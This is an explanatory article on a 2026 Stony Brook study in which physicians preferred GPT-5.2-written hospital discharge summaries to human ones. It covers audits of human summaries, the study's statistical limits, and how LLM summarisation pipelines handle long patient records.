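# The Stony Brook study of AI-written hospital discharge summaries, and the evidence around it

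## What discharge summaries are for and where they fail

In autumn 2026, researchers at Stony Brook University in New York State reported that physicians who compared AI-generated and human-written discharge summaries for 60 hospital stays preferred the AI version in 95% of cases. The stays were in internal medicine and lasted 7 to 21 days, according to the university's own release (Gasparino, 2026, *SBU Study*).

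A discharge summary records what happened in hospital and what must happen next, for the clinicians who take over the patient's care and often for the patient. The AI in this case was a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that can read documents and write new text from them. It worked from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file on a patient, which holds notes, results, orders and medication lists. The significance of the 95% figure depends partly on how good the losing summaries were, and doctors have complained about human-written summaries for decades.

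### Contents, writers and readers

A typical discharge summary opens with the reason for admission and the diagnoses. The next section, the hospital course, describes what the doctors suspected, what they found, how they treated it and how the patient responded. A medication list follows, ideally marking each drug that is new, changed or stopped and giving the reason. The summary also lists pending results, which are for tests such as biopsies that had not come back when the patient left, and follow-up, which covers the appointments, blood tests and scans that somebody outside the hospital must arrange. *What constitutes a high quality discharge summary?* explains that British guidance requires hospital doctors to tell the patient's general practitioner (GP) about medicine changes, the intended length of treatment, any monitoring and any new allergies.

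The writer may be a trainee doctor, a specialist nurse or a hospitalist (a doctor who specialises in caring for hospital inpatients). The main reader is the primary care physician, who looks after the patient outside hospital (in Britain, the GP). Emergency doctors, specialists and nursing home staff also read summaries.

Primary care physicians in the United States used to look after their own patients in the hospital. The rise of hospitalists split their care between two doctors. *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries* cites studies in which the two communicated directly only 23% to 38% of the time, so they have to rely mostly on the written summary.

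*The Seamless Transfer-of-Care Protocol*, the plan for a randomised trial of an electronic discharge tool, gives three reasons why the days after discharge are risky. Hospital doctors change many of a patient's drugs, and often nobody reconciles the old list with the new one. The patient or family takes over the care and may have to inform the primary care physician themselves. Crucial information often never passes from hospital doctors to those outside.

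### What researchers have found wrong with human-written summaries

At Yale–New Haven Hospital, nurses trained in chart review went through the records of 377 patients aged 65 or over who had gone home after an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one), heart failure or pneumonia. Horwitz, Jenq and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Quality of Discharge Summaries at an Academic Medical Center*, published the results in 2013. The summaries did well as history. All of them contained a hospital course, and nearly all listed the diagnosis and the procedures. They did badly on what the next doctor would need in order to act:

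| Item | Share of summaries containing it |
|---|---|
| Hospital course | 100% |
| Diagnosis | 97.9% |
| Laboratory results at discharge | 43.9% |
| Recommended follow-up tests or procedures | 41.9% |
| Pending results, or a statement that there were none | 12.2% |
| Number for reaching the responsible hospital doctor | 6.2% |
| Weight at discharge (heart failure patients only) | 4.1% |

Some patients presumably needed no further tests, so the 41.9% overstates the fault. The omission in the last row is harder to excuse, because doctors and patients use weight gain to notice that fluid is building up again. Most of these summaries still met the requirements of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. It requires six elements, and the average summary had 5.6 of them. Six medical societies had drawn up a list of seven elements that includes pending results and the patient's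 cognitive state. The average summary had 4.0 of these, and no summary had all seven.

Other audits found the same weaknesses, with wide variation between hospitals. *Deficits in communication and information transfer*, a 2007 review, gathered studies in which 33% to 63% of summaries lacked test results, 2% to 40% lacked discharge medications and 2% to 43% lacked follow-up plans. Results still pending at discharge were omitted even more often in a study by Martin Were and colleagues at Indiana University. HealthDay's *Discharge summaries often lack pending test results* reports that the summaries for 668 patients mentioned only 16% of their 2,927 pending tests.

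A complete summary can still be wrong. *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents* covers 90 summaries that 24 new doctors dictated in 2009. Few items were missing, apart from the reason for a medication change, which was absent from about one in six. But when reviewers compared the summaries with the charts, they found inaccurate medication items in about one in three. Results also depend on how strictly completeness is judged. In *Medication information completeness in discharge summaries from a Norwegian rural hospital*, researchers found 91.7% of the drug information they were looking for, but only 11.3% of the 240 summaries had all of it. Some wards do well by most measures. In *A retrospective analysis of discharge summaries from a tertiary care hospital*, an audit of a cancer unit, 13 of 17 recommended components were present in 95% of summaries,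 but stopped medicines appeared in only 62%.

Many summaries also reach the outpatient doctor late or not at all. At Yale, doctors and nurses dictated 46.3% of summaries on the day of discharge and 24.7% over a week later. The hospital sent 38.3% to no outpatient physician, because the records department posted copies only to doctors the writer had listed. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, the median summary took eight days to complete (Hoyer, Odonkor and colleagues, *Association Between Days to Complete Inpatient Discharge Summaries With All-Payer Hospital Readmissions*). An English hospital with a target of two working days missed it for 22.6% of 57,367 summaries (Glover, Wright and colleagues, 2022, *Improving the Timeliness of Discharge Summary Communication*). The 2007 review found that doctors had the summary at only 12% to 34% of first visits after discharge.

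Leora Horwitz, who led the Yale study, later collected more than 1,500 summaries for heart failure patients from 46 American hospitals. None met all three of her team's criteria, she told CardioExchange's editors in *Low-Quality Discharge Summaries May Have Consequences* (2015), an interview on an NEJM blog. Doctors finished 98% of summaries on the day of discharge at some hospitals and none at others, she said. This variation suggests that habits and rules matter more than any limit on what a doctor can write.

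Writing a discharge summary takes time, though the figures here are rough and don't come from timed measurements. *Study*, Newsday's report on the Stony Brook work (Spangler, 2026), gives a range of 15 minutes to more than an hour. Rachel Wong, a physician and one of the study's corresponding authors, told Newsday that weeks or months of reports "could take hours" to go through.

Hospitals have tried to fix the faults without AI. Foad, Lippert and Lippert (2026) reviewed several attempts in *Bridging Inpatient and Outpatient Care*. When doctors on British acute wards adopted a ten-point template, compliance with the required contents rose from 55% to 97% in seven months, and the doctors found the summaries quicker to write. A 48-hour deadline for six Canadian teams raised on-time completion from 62% to 75%, with uneven effects on quality. The template result suggests that if an LLM fills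 in a well-designed outline and the doctor starts from a blank page, some of the LLM's advantage in completeness may come from the outline.

### Whether better summaries lead to healthier patients

Incident reports from primary care and the files of doctors' legal defence bodies point to poor discharge communication as a cause of harm, according to *What makes a “successful” or “unsuccessful” discharge letter?*. Such reports establish that harm happens but are a poor guide to how often. Most attempts to quantify it have found only correlations.

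In a Johns Hopkins study of 87,994 discharges in 2013 and 2014, Hoyer and colleagues looked at readmission, an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. After they adjusted for age, illness, length of stay and other factors, the odds of readmission were 9% higher when the summary took more than three days. In general medicine, the adjusted readmission rate was 22.4% for patients with these late summaries and 21.1% for the rest. There was no difference among surgical patients. Of all the patients who were readmitted, 42.8% came back before anyone had finished the summary of their first stay.

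Hoyer and colleagues doubted that the delay caused the readmissions. An overstretched ward may be late with its paperwork and also careless about arranging follow-up, and the poor follow-up could be what leads to readmission. Readmission could even cause the delay, since a doctor has less reason to hurry with a summary once the patient is back in hospital.

The evidence on content and delivery is open to the same doubt. In Horwitz's study of 46 hospitals, patients whose summaries were fuller and had gone to outside clinicians were less likely to return. *Risk factors for hospital readmission in older adults within 30 days* covered patients who needed a GP's follow-up. Researchers found the summary in the primary care record for 79% of those who came back and 93% of those who did not, but they could see only about half of the primary care records.

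It is also hard to show that medication errors in discharge summaries lead to readmissions. *Evaluating insulin information provided on discharge summaries in a secondary care hospital* describes two patients whose summaries had discrepancies about insulin and who returned with diabetes-related problems. The researchers could not say definitively that the summaries were to blame, because many other factors contribute to readmission. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, good summaries "are associated with" fewer medication errors and readmissions, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

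One Canadian trial avoided confounding by randomly assigning 1,399 patients either to an electronic tool already known to produce high-quality summaries or to the usual dictated ones. *A randomised controlled trial assessing the efficacy of an electronic discharge communication* (2017) reports no reduction in death or readmission at 90 days, or in patient-reported adverse events at 30 days, although physicians and patients liked the tool. The trial does not show that summaries are unimportant, since many readmissions come from the disease itself and no document will prevent them. But it is a reason to be cautious about inferring that patients will do better when physicians rate their summaries higher. Foad and colleagues, who found only seven eligible studies on timeliness and quality, concluded that researchers still need to establish causation.

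### Why long stays are harder

Suppose Mrs Hale, aged 81, spends 16 days in hospital with pneumonia on top of heart failure. Her record contains a daily note from the ward team, plus notes from the heart specialists, the physiotherapist, the nurses and several night doctors. None of them saw her whole stay, and the doctor who writes the summary may have met her only two days before she leaves.

On day 3 the team raises her dose of furosemide, a drug that clears excess fluid, to 80 mg a day. On day 11 her kidney function worsens and they cut it to 40 mg. Many EHRs let a doctor start today's note by copying yesterday's, so "furosemide 80 mg" can stay in the record for days after the dose was cut. Whoever writes the summary must notice that the entries conflict, work out which dose is current and explain why it changed. There is far less to reconcile after a two-day stay.

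The research on human-written summaries gives this reasoning only modest support. Patients in the Yale study stayed 3.5 days on average, so the faults described above are common in short stays too. Were and colleagues found that length of stay made no difference to whether summaries mentioned pending tests. At Johns Hopkins, each extra day in hospital was associated with a delay of 0.01 days in completing the summary, or about five hours for a three-week stay. Few would dispute that long stays mean more work, and they may plausibly lead to worse summaries, but these studies do not establish that they do.

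### Names for the errors, and for the ways of studying them

Mrs Hale's record can also illustrate three kinds of error. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, used the same three categories to check AI-written text, but they apply equally to text written by a tired resident.

| Error | Line in the record | Faulty line in the summary |
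|---|---|---|
| **Omission**: a clinically relevant fact is in the record but missing from the summary | "CT chest: pneumonia, right lower lobe. Also 8 mm nodule, left upper lobe; repeat scan in 3 months." | "CT chest confirmed pneumonia in the right lower lobe." |
| **Inaccuracy**: the summary states a fact from the record wrongly | "Day 11: furosemide cut from 80 mg to 40 mg daily, kidney function worse." | "Continue furosemide 80 mg daily." |
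| **Hallucination**: nothing in the record supports the statement | "Home today. Primary care physician to check kidney function within a week." (No entry mentions a heart clinic.) | "Primary care physician to check kidney function within a week. Heart clinic appointment booked." |

Mrs Hale's primary care physician has only the summary and so cannot tell that the nodule is missing. The hospital doctor who reviews the summary before signing it can catch all three errors, but only by going back to the record. To be sure that nobody booked a heart clinic appointment, the doctor would have to search the entire record.

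Studies comparing AI and human summaries often use a paired design, in which reviewers compare the AI and human summaries of the same stay, so that neither side gets the easier patients. In a blinded review, the raters do not know whether a person or a model wrote the text, so their opinion of AI is less likely to affect their scores. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, used both methods at a Dutch hospital and also shuffled the order within each pair. Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, also paired their reports but told the raters which ones were AI-assisted, and they acknowledge that hiding the labels would have made the comparison stronger.

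A harm rating is a reviewer's estimate of how severe or how likely the harm from an error would be. Kornblith's scale runs up to 7, where 4 means potential permanent harm. The wrong furosemide dose might score fairly high even if Mrs Hale's pharmacist spotted it the same afternoon, because reviewers rate what they think could happen and don't check what happened to the patient.

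## The Stony Brook study: design, results and limits

The Stony Brook researchers used a paired comparison and harm ratings. Their study appeared online in October 2026 in *Digital Medicine*, a Nature partner journal. This account is based on two sources, Gasparino's release for the university and Spangler's report in Newsday.

### How the researchers set up the comparison

The study covered 60 internal medicine stays of 7 to 21 days at Stony Brook University Hospital. It was retrospective, meaning that the researchers used data the hospital already held. For each stay, they had GPT-5.2, a model OpenAI released in December 2025, write a discharge summary. Hospitalists and primary care physicians then compared this summary with the one a person had written.

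Clinicians helped design the method, starting from what a physician needs to know after the patient's discharge. According to Gasparino, the model organised the patient's records and summarised the core information within a few minutes. The study therefore did not test simply pasting a chart into a chatbot, and the clinicians' decisions about what the summary should contain may partly explain the result.

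Long stays are probably hard for models as well as doctors to summarize, so the Stony Brook team did not give the model an easy test. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), a University of Wisconsin study, had physicians rate summaries that GPT-4o and two smaller models wrote from the notes of three to five patient visits. The physicians tended to rate summaries of longer notes as less thorough (a correlation of −0.31). That correlation may not hold for GPT-5.2, because the models tested were older and the researchers deliberately prompted them to include mistakes in many of the summaries. Since the Stony Brook team included no short stays, they could not show whether the model's advantage grows with the length of the stay.

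Doctors presumably wrote the human summaries during ordinary work, with other patients waiting. The comparison is therefore a fair test of which document a primary care physician would rather receive today, but a less fair test of what doctors can write when they have time. A hospital that adopted the tool would have a doctor edit the model's draft before sending it out, and neither account gives results for edited drafts.

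### What the reviewers found

The reviewers preferred the AI summary in 95% of stays. They rated the AI summaries higher for overall quality, readability, accuracy and completeness, and found fewer clinically relevant omissions in them. According to Gasparino, the primary care physicians also found the AI summaries clearer, easier to go over with patients and caregivers, and more helpful for arranging follow-up.

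Their opinion matters most here because they are the main readers. But the hospital stays were already over, so they were predicting how useful the document would be, not using it to arrange a real patient's care.

Stony Brook researchers had made a similar comparison in *Towards Inpatient Discharge Summary Automation via Large Language Models* (2024). Internal medicine faculty rated GPT-4o's summaries higher than human-written ones for quality and readability, but equal for factuality and completeness. In the 2026 study, the AI scored higher on all four. The newer model may well be the reason, though the method, patient mix and reviewers could also have changed between the two studies.

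### How much weight 95% of 60 stays can bear

If each stay produced one verdict, 95% means that reviewers chose the AI summary for 57 of the 60 stays. Luck cannot plausibly explain that, because if they had decided by tossing a coin, the chance of them choosing the AI summary at least 57 times would be less than one in a trillion.

The exact percentage is less certain. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for it, using a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The simplest formula breaks down so close to 100%: here its upper limit would be 100.5%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With p for the observed share (0.95), n for the number of stays (60) and z for the usual multiplier (1.96), its limits are:

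(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

= (0.982 ± 0.064) ÷ 1.064

= 0.86 and 0.98

The result is therefore compatible with a true preference rate of about 86% to 98% among stays like these, a large majority even at the low end.

The interval covers only chance variation in a sample of 60, and it assumes that the sample was random. It doesn't account for anything particular to this hospital, its doctors or the reviewers. The quality of discharge summaries varies greatly between American hospitals, so the same model's summaries might win less often where doctors write better ones. Results could also differ in other specialties. In the Dutch evaluation by Mehri and colleagues, correctness scores for AI summaries varied much more in neurology and emergency medicine than in orthopaedics.

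The 95% figure also doesn't show how strong the preferences were, since 57 narrow wins and 57 overwhelming ones would give the same percentage. The average scores would help to distinguish these cases, but the text of the two accounts gives only the direction of the difference between them.

### Why similar harm ratings do not establish equal safety

Reviewers found errors in both the AI and the human summaries. They also estimated how severe the harm from those errors would be and how likely it was, and the difference between AI and human summaries was not statistically significant on either measure. This does not show that the two are equally safe. There may be no important difference, or there may be one that the study was too small, or its measurements too variable, to detect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call inferring no difference from a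 non-significant result one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature.

Suppose reviewers found a seriously dangerous error in three of the 60 human summaries and six of the 60 AI summaries, all from different stays. The AI's rate would be double the doctors', but an exact test on those nine cases gives a p-value of 0.51. This means that if the two kinds of summary were equally dangerous, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. With three dangerous human summaries, the p-value would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if at least 12 AI summaries were dangerous.

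Even if none of the 60 AI summaries had contained a dangerous error, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. In a hospital with 2,000 such stays a year, that would be about 100 patients.

In these invented numbers, an error either causes harm or doesn't. The Stony Brook reviewers estimated the severity and likelihood of harm, and graded ratings can pick up smaller differences than a simple count. But an average rating is poor at detecting rare disasters, because many trivial errors can obscure the one that would have put somebody back in hospital.

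Researchers who want to show that two things are equally safe need an equivalence test. In the procedure that Tomek and colleagues recommend, they first choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, perhaps half a point on a seven-point harm scale like Kornblith's. They then test two hypotheses, that the AI's errors are worse by more than half a point and that they are milder by more than half a point. If they can reject both, they can call the summaries equivalent for practical purposes. They can reach the same decision by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.5 and +0.5. Neither account of the Stony Brook study mentions an equivalence test or gives a confidence interval for the harm ratings.

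The AI summaries may also have been safer, with 60 stays too few to prove it. If reviewers rated the harm from each error separately, a summary with fewer errors of the same average severity would do less harm in total.

### What the two accounts leave out

Several details missing from the press release and the newspaper story would change how far the 95% figure can be trusted. Both formats have little room for methods, so these gaps are not faults in the study itself.

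It would help to know how many physicians judged the summaries. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 healthcare studies in which people rated a model's output, and found that panels generally had five members or fewer. If four physicians judged all 60 stays, the result would depend heavily on their individual tastes, and adding another 600 stays would not change that. It would also help to know where the reviewers worked and whether any of them had helped design the AI's method, since people who have listed what a good summary should contain will tend to like a summary written to that list.

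How the researchers combined the reviewers' opinions could matter just as much. If five physicians judged each stay independently and each preferred the AI summary 80% of the time, a majority would favour the AI summary in 94% of stays. Counting each opinion separately could instead make the result look more precise than it is. Two opinions on each of the 60 stays would give 120 verdicts, and a Wilson interval for 114 wins out of 120 runs from about 90% to 98%. That is narrower than the interval for 60 stays, but it partly overstates the precision because two physicians reading the same pair of documents are likely to agree.

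Agreement between physicians varies a good deal across studies. It was low among the physician raters in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, a Swiss study of internal medicine cases. The Wisconsin raters, who had trained together on example cases, agreed closely. At Stony Brook, hospitalists and primary care physicians may have wanted different things, and an overall preference could hide that disagreement. A hospitalist may care about an accurate account of the stay, while a primary care physician may mostly want to know what to do next.

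Neither Gasparino nor Spangler mentions whether the reviewers knew which summary came from the model. If they did, enthusiasm for AI or suspicion of it could have swayed them. Removing the labels might not have solved the problem. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, gave primary care doctors in England short summaries of invented patient records without naming the author. The doctors correctly identified the author as a clinician or GPT-4 89.8% of the time.

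Knowing the source may not change the ratings much. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five Israeli physicians rated AI answers to clinical questions in two rounds, knowing the source in only one. The median score was 4 out of 5 both times. But the questions differed between rounds and the panel was tiny, so this is another non-significant result that cannot rule out a difference.

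Wong told Newsday that the AI's writing was simpler and more concise, but neither account includes a word count. If the AI summaries were shorter than the doctors' and still omitted less, that would be a considerable achievement. If they were longer, they may have been more complete only because they included more text, which would take longer to read. A reviewer comparing two documents may reward detail that a busy doctor would skip. Earlier models had trouble leaving out unnecessary detail. When Shemtob and colleagues asked both clinicians and GPT-4 for about 100 words, raters agreed that the text was free of superfluous information in 91.9% of their ratings of clinicians' summaries and 40.5% of their ratings of GPT-4's.

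The accuracy scores are more reliable if the reviewers checked the summaries against the patient's record. Someone who has only the two summaries can see where they conflict but often can't tell which is right, and won't notice a fact that both leave out. To a reader without the record, Mrs Hale's summary with the invented heart clinic appointment looks more helpful than an accurate summary that mentions no appointment. Ben Shitrit and colleagues found that physicians' satisfaction with an answer had no correlation with the accuracy or relevance of the literature it cited, so approval shouldn't be treated as a check of the facts.

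The accounts also give no separate counts of inaccuracies and hallucinations. Spangler writes that the models made fewer errors or omissions than doctors. Gasparino reports that the models' summaries had fewer missing details and scored higher for accuracy, but that both kinds of document contained errors. A model could omit less than a doctor and still invent more. A hospital would want to know how common each kind of fault is, because a doctor checking the draft has to look for them in different ways.

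### Whether the tool saves doctors' time

According to Gasparino, the study concluded that AI could help physicians prepare summaries more efficiently. The evidence in the two accounts is that the model produced each summary in a few minutes, while Spangler says a doctor takes from 15 minutes to more than an hour. The difference between these times is not the time saved, because a doctor must still read the draft, compare it with the record and correct it. Neither account reports that anyone timed this work.

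The Wisconsin study gives a rough idea of how long a thorough check takes. According to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, junior physicians took a median of 10.9 minutes to read a patient's notes, read the AI summary and score it. The notes had a median length of just under 3,000 words and the summaries about 330. At that pace, checking the summary of a stay with 20,000 words of notes would take more than an hour, which is as long as it may take to write the summary by hand.

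That estimate is probably too pessimistic for most doctors. The Wisconsin raters also had to fill in a questionnaire, and they did not know the patients. A hospitalist who has looked after someone for a week can confirm much of a draft from memory and look up only the doses, results and appointments. Doctors who write summaries from scratch do not read every word of the chart either. But a quick check catches only the errors the doctor thinks to look for, and the doctor may have met the patient late in a long stay.

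Other institutions have had the same difficulty. UW Health's *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026) says that comparing AI summaries with full charts is mentally draining and takes physicians away from patients, and the health system has built an AI tool to do the checking. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot in which the time doctors saved was modest compared with the effort they felt they had been spared.

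The passage that Spangler quotes from the Stony Brook paper is more carefully worded. It refers to the "potential" to reduce cognitive burden, meaning the mental effort of sifting the record. That may be the better claim, because correcting a decent draft could be less tiring than writing from scratch even if it takes nearly as long, though neither account reports measuring effort either.

### What the researchers and an outside physician make of it

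Daniel Morgan, a physician and epidemiology professor at the University of Maryland, has written about AI in medicine and had no part in the study. He told Spangler that it was "a good study, rigorously done", and that commercial applications could follow in six to 18 months. His praise is some reassurance about the methods that the two accounts don't describe, although Newsday did not report his view of any particular method.

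In arguing for the technology, Morgan said that doctors now spend two or three times as many hours at a computer screen as they do talking with patients, and that AI would replace administrative work that they dislike and "don't do all that well". The audits of human-written summaries support his claim that doctors don't do this work well. But AI may not give them those hours back, because checking a draft is also screen work.

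Wong stressed that patients are vulnerable when they leave hospital and that a long and complicated stay makes it easy for information to get lost. She also said that the AI summarises in a way that "won't miss things". That goes further than the study, in which reviewers found fewer omissions, rather than none, in the AI summaries.

Fusheng Wang, a computer scientist and the other corresponding author, expects hospitals to run pilot programmes before they adopt AI widely. He told Spangler that the technology was no longer the problem and that the remaining challenges were in implementation, because hospitals need protocols for using the models and must maintain and evaluate them over time. He has a point about maintenance, since GPT-5.2 was already about ten months old when the study appeared, and a hospital that moves to another model cannot assume that the 95% figure will still hold. But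 it seems early to call the technical problems solved while the AI summaries still contain errors that a doctor has to find.

Wang and his co-authors want a doctor to find these errors. Wang said that human doctors "have to be in the loop" and remain in charge of diagnoses. Gasparino reports that the co-authors think a physician must review and verify any AI draft before it goes into a patient's record. Neither account describes a test in which doctors reviewed the drafts and someone counted the errors they caught. Some errors are probably easier to catch than others. A doctor who reads "Continue furosemide 80 mg daily" in Mrs Hale's draft can look up the dose, but the draft omits the lung nodule, so there is no line about it to check.

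## How a language model turns a hospital record into a summary

Before the model writes anything, software selects notes and data from the record, puts them in order and adds instructions. The model generates a draft from this material. In some systems, a model then checks the draft before a clinician sees it. Almost any of these steps could leave out Mrs Hale's lung nodule.

The two accounts of the Stony Brook study only outline its method, but researchers elsewhere have documented three designs in detail. Mehri and colleagues, at the university hospital in Groningen, tested Drafted Hospital Course, a tool from the American electronic health record supplier Epic. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a system the team built at Imperial College London with junior doctors from the college's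 partner hospitals. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) describes MedAgentBrief, which Stanford later tried on a ward.

| | Epic's tool in Groningen | Imperial's system | Stanford's MedAgentBrief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Several in testing, Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ward |
| Main input | Problem list, coded events, certain types of note | Free-text notes, minus those that doctors found uninformative | Admission note and progress notes |
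| Instructions | One standard prompt for all departments | Section templates with four worked examples | A prompt for each step |
| Requests to the model | Usually one | One, plus five if the record is too long | Roughly one per note, plus a check |
| Text produced | Hospital course | Clinical summary; plan and requested actions | One-line summary, hospital course, summary by problem |

None of these systems writes the whole discharge summary. The medication list, for instance, still has to come from the EHR or the doctor.

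### Selecting and ordering the notes

In Groningen, the model received laboratory results, scans, vital signs and details of operations only if somebody had written them into a note. If the radiologist reported the nodule on Mrs Hale's CT scan but the ward doctor wrote only "CT: pneumonia" in that day's note, the model would not receive any information about the nodule, and no prompt could recover it.

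Missing input probably doesn't explain most of the omissions, though. Reviewers gave 20 of the 292 Groningen drafts a completeness score of 2 or less out of 5. Seven of these lacked diagnostic tests, but ten lacked the clinical course and nine lacked the management plan, both of which doctors normally write in their notes.

The Imperial team began by watching junior doctors write discharge summaries. The doctors relied on admission notes, ward round notes, specialist reviews, operation notes and test results. After a first round of testing, the team removed many other documents from the model's input, including some nursing notes. This reduces clutter, but a nurse may be the only person who recorded Mrs Hale's weight on the day she left. Doctors rejected fewer drafts in the second round, but the team had also changed the prompt and let doctors accept a draft with minor changes, so removing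 the documents may not be the reason.

In its tests at Stanford, MedAgentBrief used notes from physicians, dietitians and therapists. On the ward it used only signed physician notes and produced its drafts at midnight, according to the project's conference abstract, *MedAgentBrief*. A draft that arrives on the morning of discharge therefore contains nothing from that day's notes. The request for Mrs Hale to have a kidney test within a week appears only in the note from the day she went home, so her doctor would have to add it.

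The order of the notes matters. One note raised Mrs Hale's furosemide dose and a later one cut it, and without their order a model has no basis for choosing between the doses. Epic's tool labels each note with its date, author and the author's role. The Imperial team also put the notes in order, but had to remove dates and times to protect patients' privacy, and report that this made it harder for the model to sequence events. A hospital using the system for its own patients would not have to remove them.

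### Fitting a long stay into the model

A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, covers the instructions, the notes and the model's answer. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The models used in Groningen and at Imperial each had a context window of 128,000 tokens.

Consider a 21-day stay with five notes a day of 800 words each, and assume the common rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word:

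21 × 5 × 800 = 84,000 words

84,000 ÷ 0.75 = 112,000 tokens

That leaves 16,000 tokens. Epic's tool allowed up to 4,096 for the answer, so about 12,000 would remain for the instructions, the problem list and the labels on the notes. The stay fits, but a sixth daily note would bring the total to 134,400 tokens, which is over the limit. The wording of the notes might also make the stay too long to fit, because drug names, abbreviations and strings of results tend to break into more tokens than ordinary prose. At 1.5 tokens per word, the original 84,000 words would take up 126,000 tokens and leave too little room for a full-length answer.

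When a record is too long for the model, the software can reject it, cut part of it, split it or condense it. Cutting either end is risky because the oldest notes explain why the patient came in and the newest contain the plan for going home. Neither Groningen nor Imperial cut anything for length. In Groningen, records rarely exceeded the limit, and when they did, Epic's tool sent the notes in several requests.

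Imperial's system split an over-long record into five parts. Each part overlapped the next by 1,000 tokens, which made the split less likely to separate a statement from its context. GPT-4 then removed repeated information from each part, with instructions not to change the wording or order, and the system joined the results. GPT-4 could miss repetition because it processed each part separately, and a sentence that a doctor copied from day 3 to day 12 would probably appear in two different parts. It could also mistake two medication lists that differ only in the dose of furosemide for duplicates and delete the one that matters.

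Condensing the record in stages caused problems in an earlier version of Epic's tool. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested it at NYU Langone Health in New York on stays of four to eight days, a range they chose partly to avoid the limits of the models. GPT-3.5 summarised each note, and GPT-4 combined these summaries into daily summaries and then into lists of what had changed since the day before. The final draft was therefore a summary of summaries, which Small and colleagues report frequently led to errors in the order of events. If the summary of Mrs Hale's day 11 keeps the worsening kidney function but drops the dose change, later steps cannot restore the dose change.

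Newer models mostly don't need these workarounds. GPT-5.2, the model used in the Stony Brook study, has a window of 400,000 tokens, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. The 21-day stay would fill just over a quarter of that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a window of a million. At five notes a day, a patient would have to stay for nearly six months to exceed either limit.

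But a record that fits into the window can still contain more text than the model can use well. Carenzo and colleagues warn that this usable amount, the effective window, is limited too, and that complicated cases tend to come with more documents. A larger window also doesn't settle which of two conflicting notes is right.

### Instructing the model and generating the text

Groningen used the same prompt for all 16 departments in the study. Epic keeps the exact wording secret, but Mehri and colleagues describe its contents. The prompt defines the task, the readers and the format. It also includes instructions to report clinically relevant events rather than routine detail, and discourages inferences the notes don't support.

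Leaving out routine detail requires judging what is routine, and a small nodule in a patient with pneumonia may not look important. The format can also limit how much detail fits. The Groningen drafts averaged 124 words, against 204 for the doctors' versions. The longest draft had 176 words, while the longest doctor's version had 966. The model therefore gave a complicated stay hardly more space than a simple one. A draft that short may suit a patient who had a knee operation, but it leaves little room to describe three weeks of changing treatment.

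Imperial's templates followed British standards for discharge summaries. Doctors and data scientists revised the prompt over three rounds, using 43 cases. From the second round, the prompt included four of the best earlier drafts as examples. They then tested the final prompt on nine cases they had held back, because a prompt tends to perform better on the cases used to revise it. The doctors refused to sign one of the nine drafts, but with so few cases, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%.

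The Imperial prompt also had the model spell out abbreviations. This helps patients and GPs, but "PT" can mean physiotherapy, prothrombin time (a clotting test) or patient. If the model picks the wrong meaning, readers no longer see the ambiguous abbreviation, which they might have questioned. The model also struggled to produce a single plan when specialists, such as kidney and heart doctors, had made different recommendations, whereas a doctor writing the summary could phone them both.

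Once it has the notes and instructions, the model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations of the text so far. Epic's tool ran at a temperature of 0, so the model always took the most probable token. This makes the output more repeatable, but the most probable wording is not always true. In one of Shemtob and colleagues' simulated records, a doctor raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient tolerated the starting dose. GPT-4 gave a plausible but incorrect reason for the increase, "worsening control" of the disease, although nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show how well the diabetes was controlled.

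A draft can also mislead without containing a false statement. Stanford University describes one that correctly reported a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader would assume that the original infection still needed treatment.

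Sometimes the system produces no draft, as happened in six of the 300 cases first selected in Groningen. At Imperial, a content filter blocked some clinical notes because it classed their language as violent, and the team had to change the filter's settings. These failures are a nuisance, but the doctor can see that the draft is missing.

### What several steps gain over one prompt

In MedAgentBrief, the model first drafts a summary from only the admission note and the last progress note, which show why the patient came in and their current condition. The model then goes through the remaining notes in date order, one at a time, adding important information and tagging each new statement with the number of the note it came from. Finally, the model looks for claims that the notes don't support, and the software turns the tags into links.

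In this sequence, the model could overwrite a newer fact with an older one. Mrs Hale's first draft might contain her current furosemide dose, 40 mg, from her last note. The model then reads the note from day 3, when the team raised the dose to 80 mg, and could replace the current dose with that one. To avoid this, it has to treat each added note as possibly out of date.

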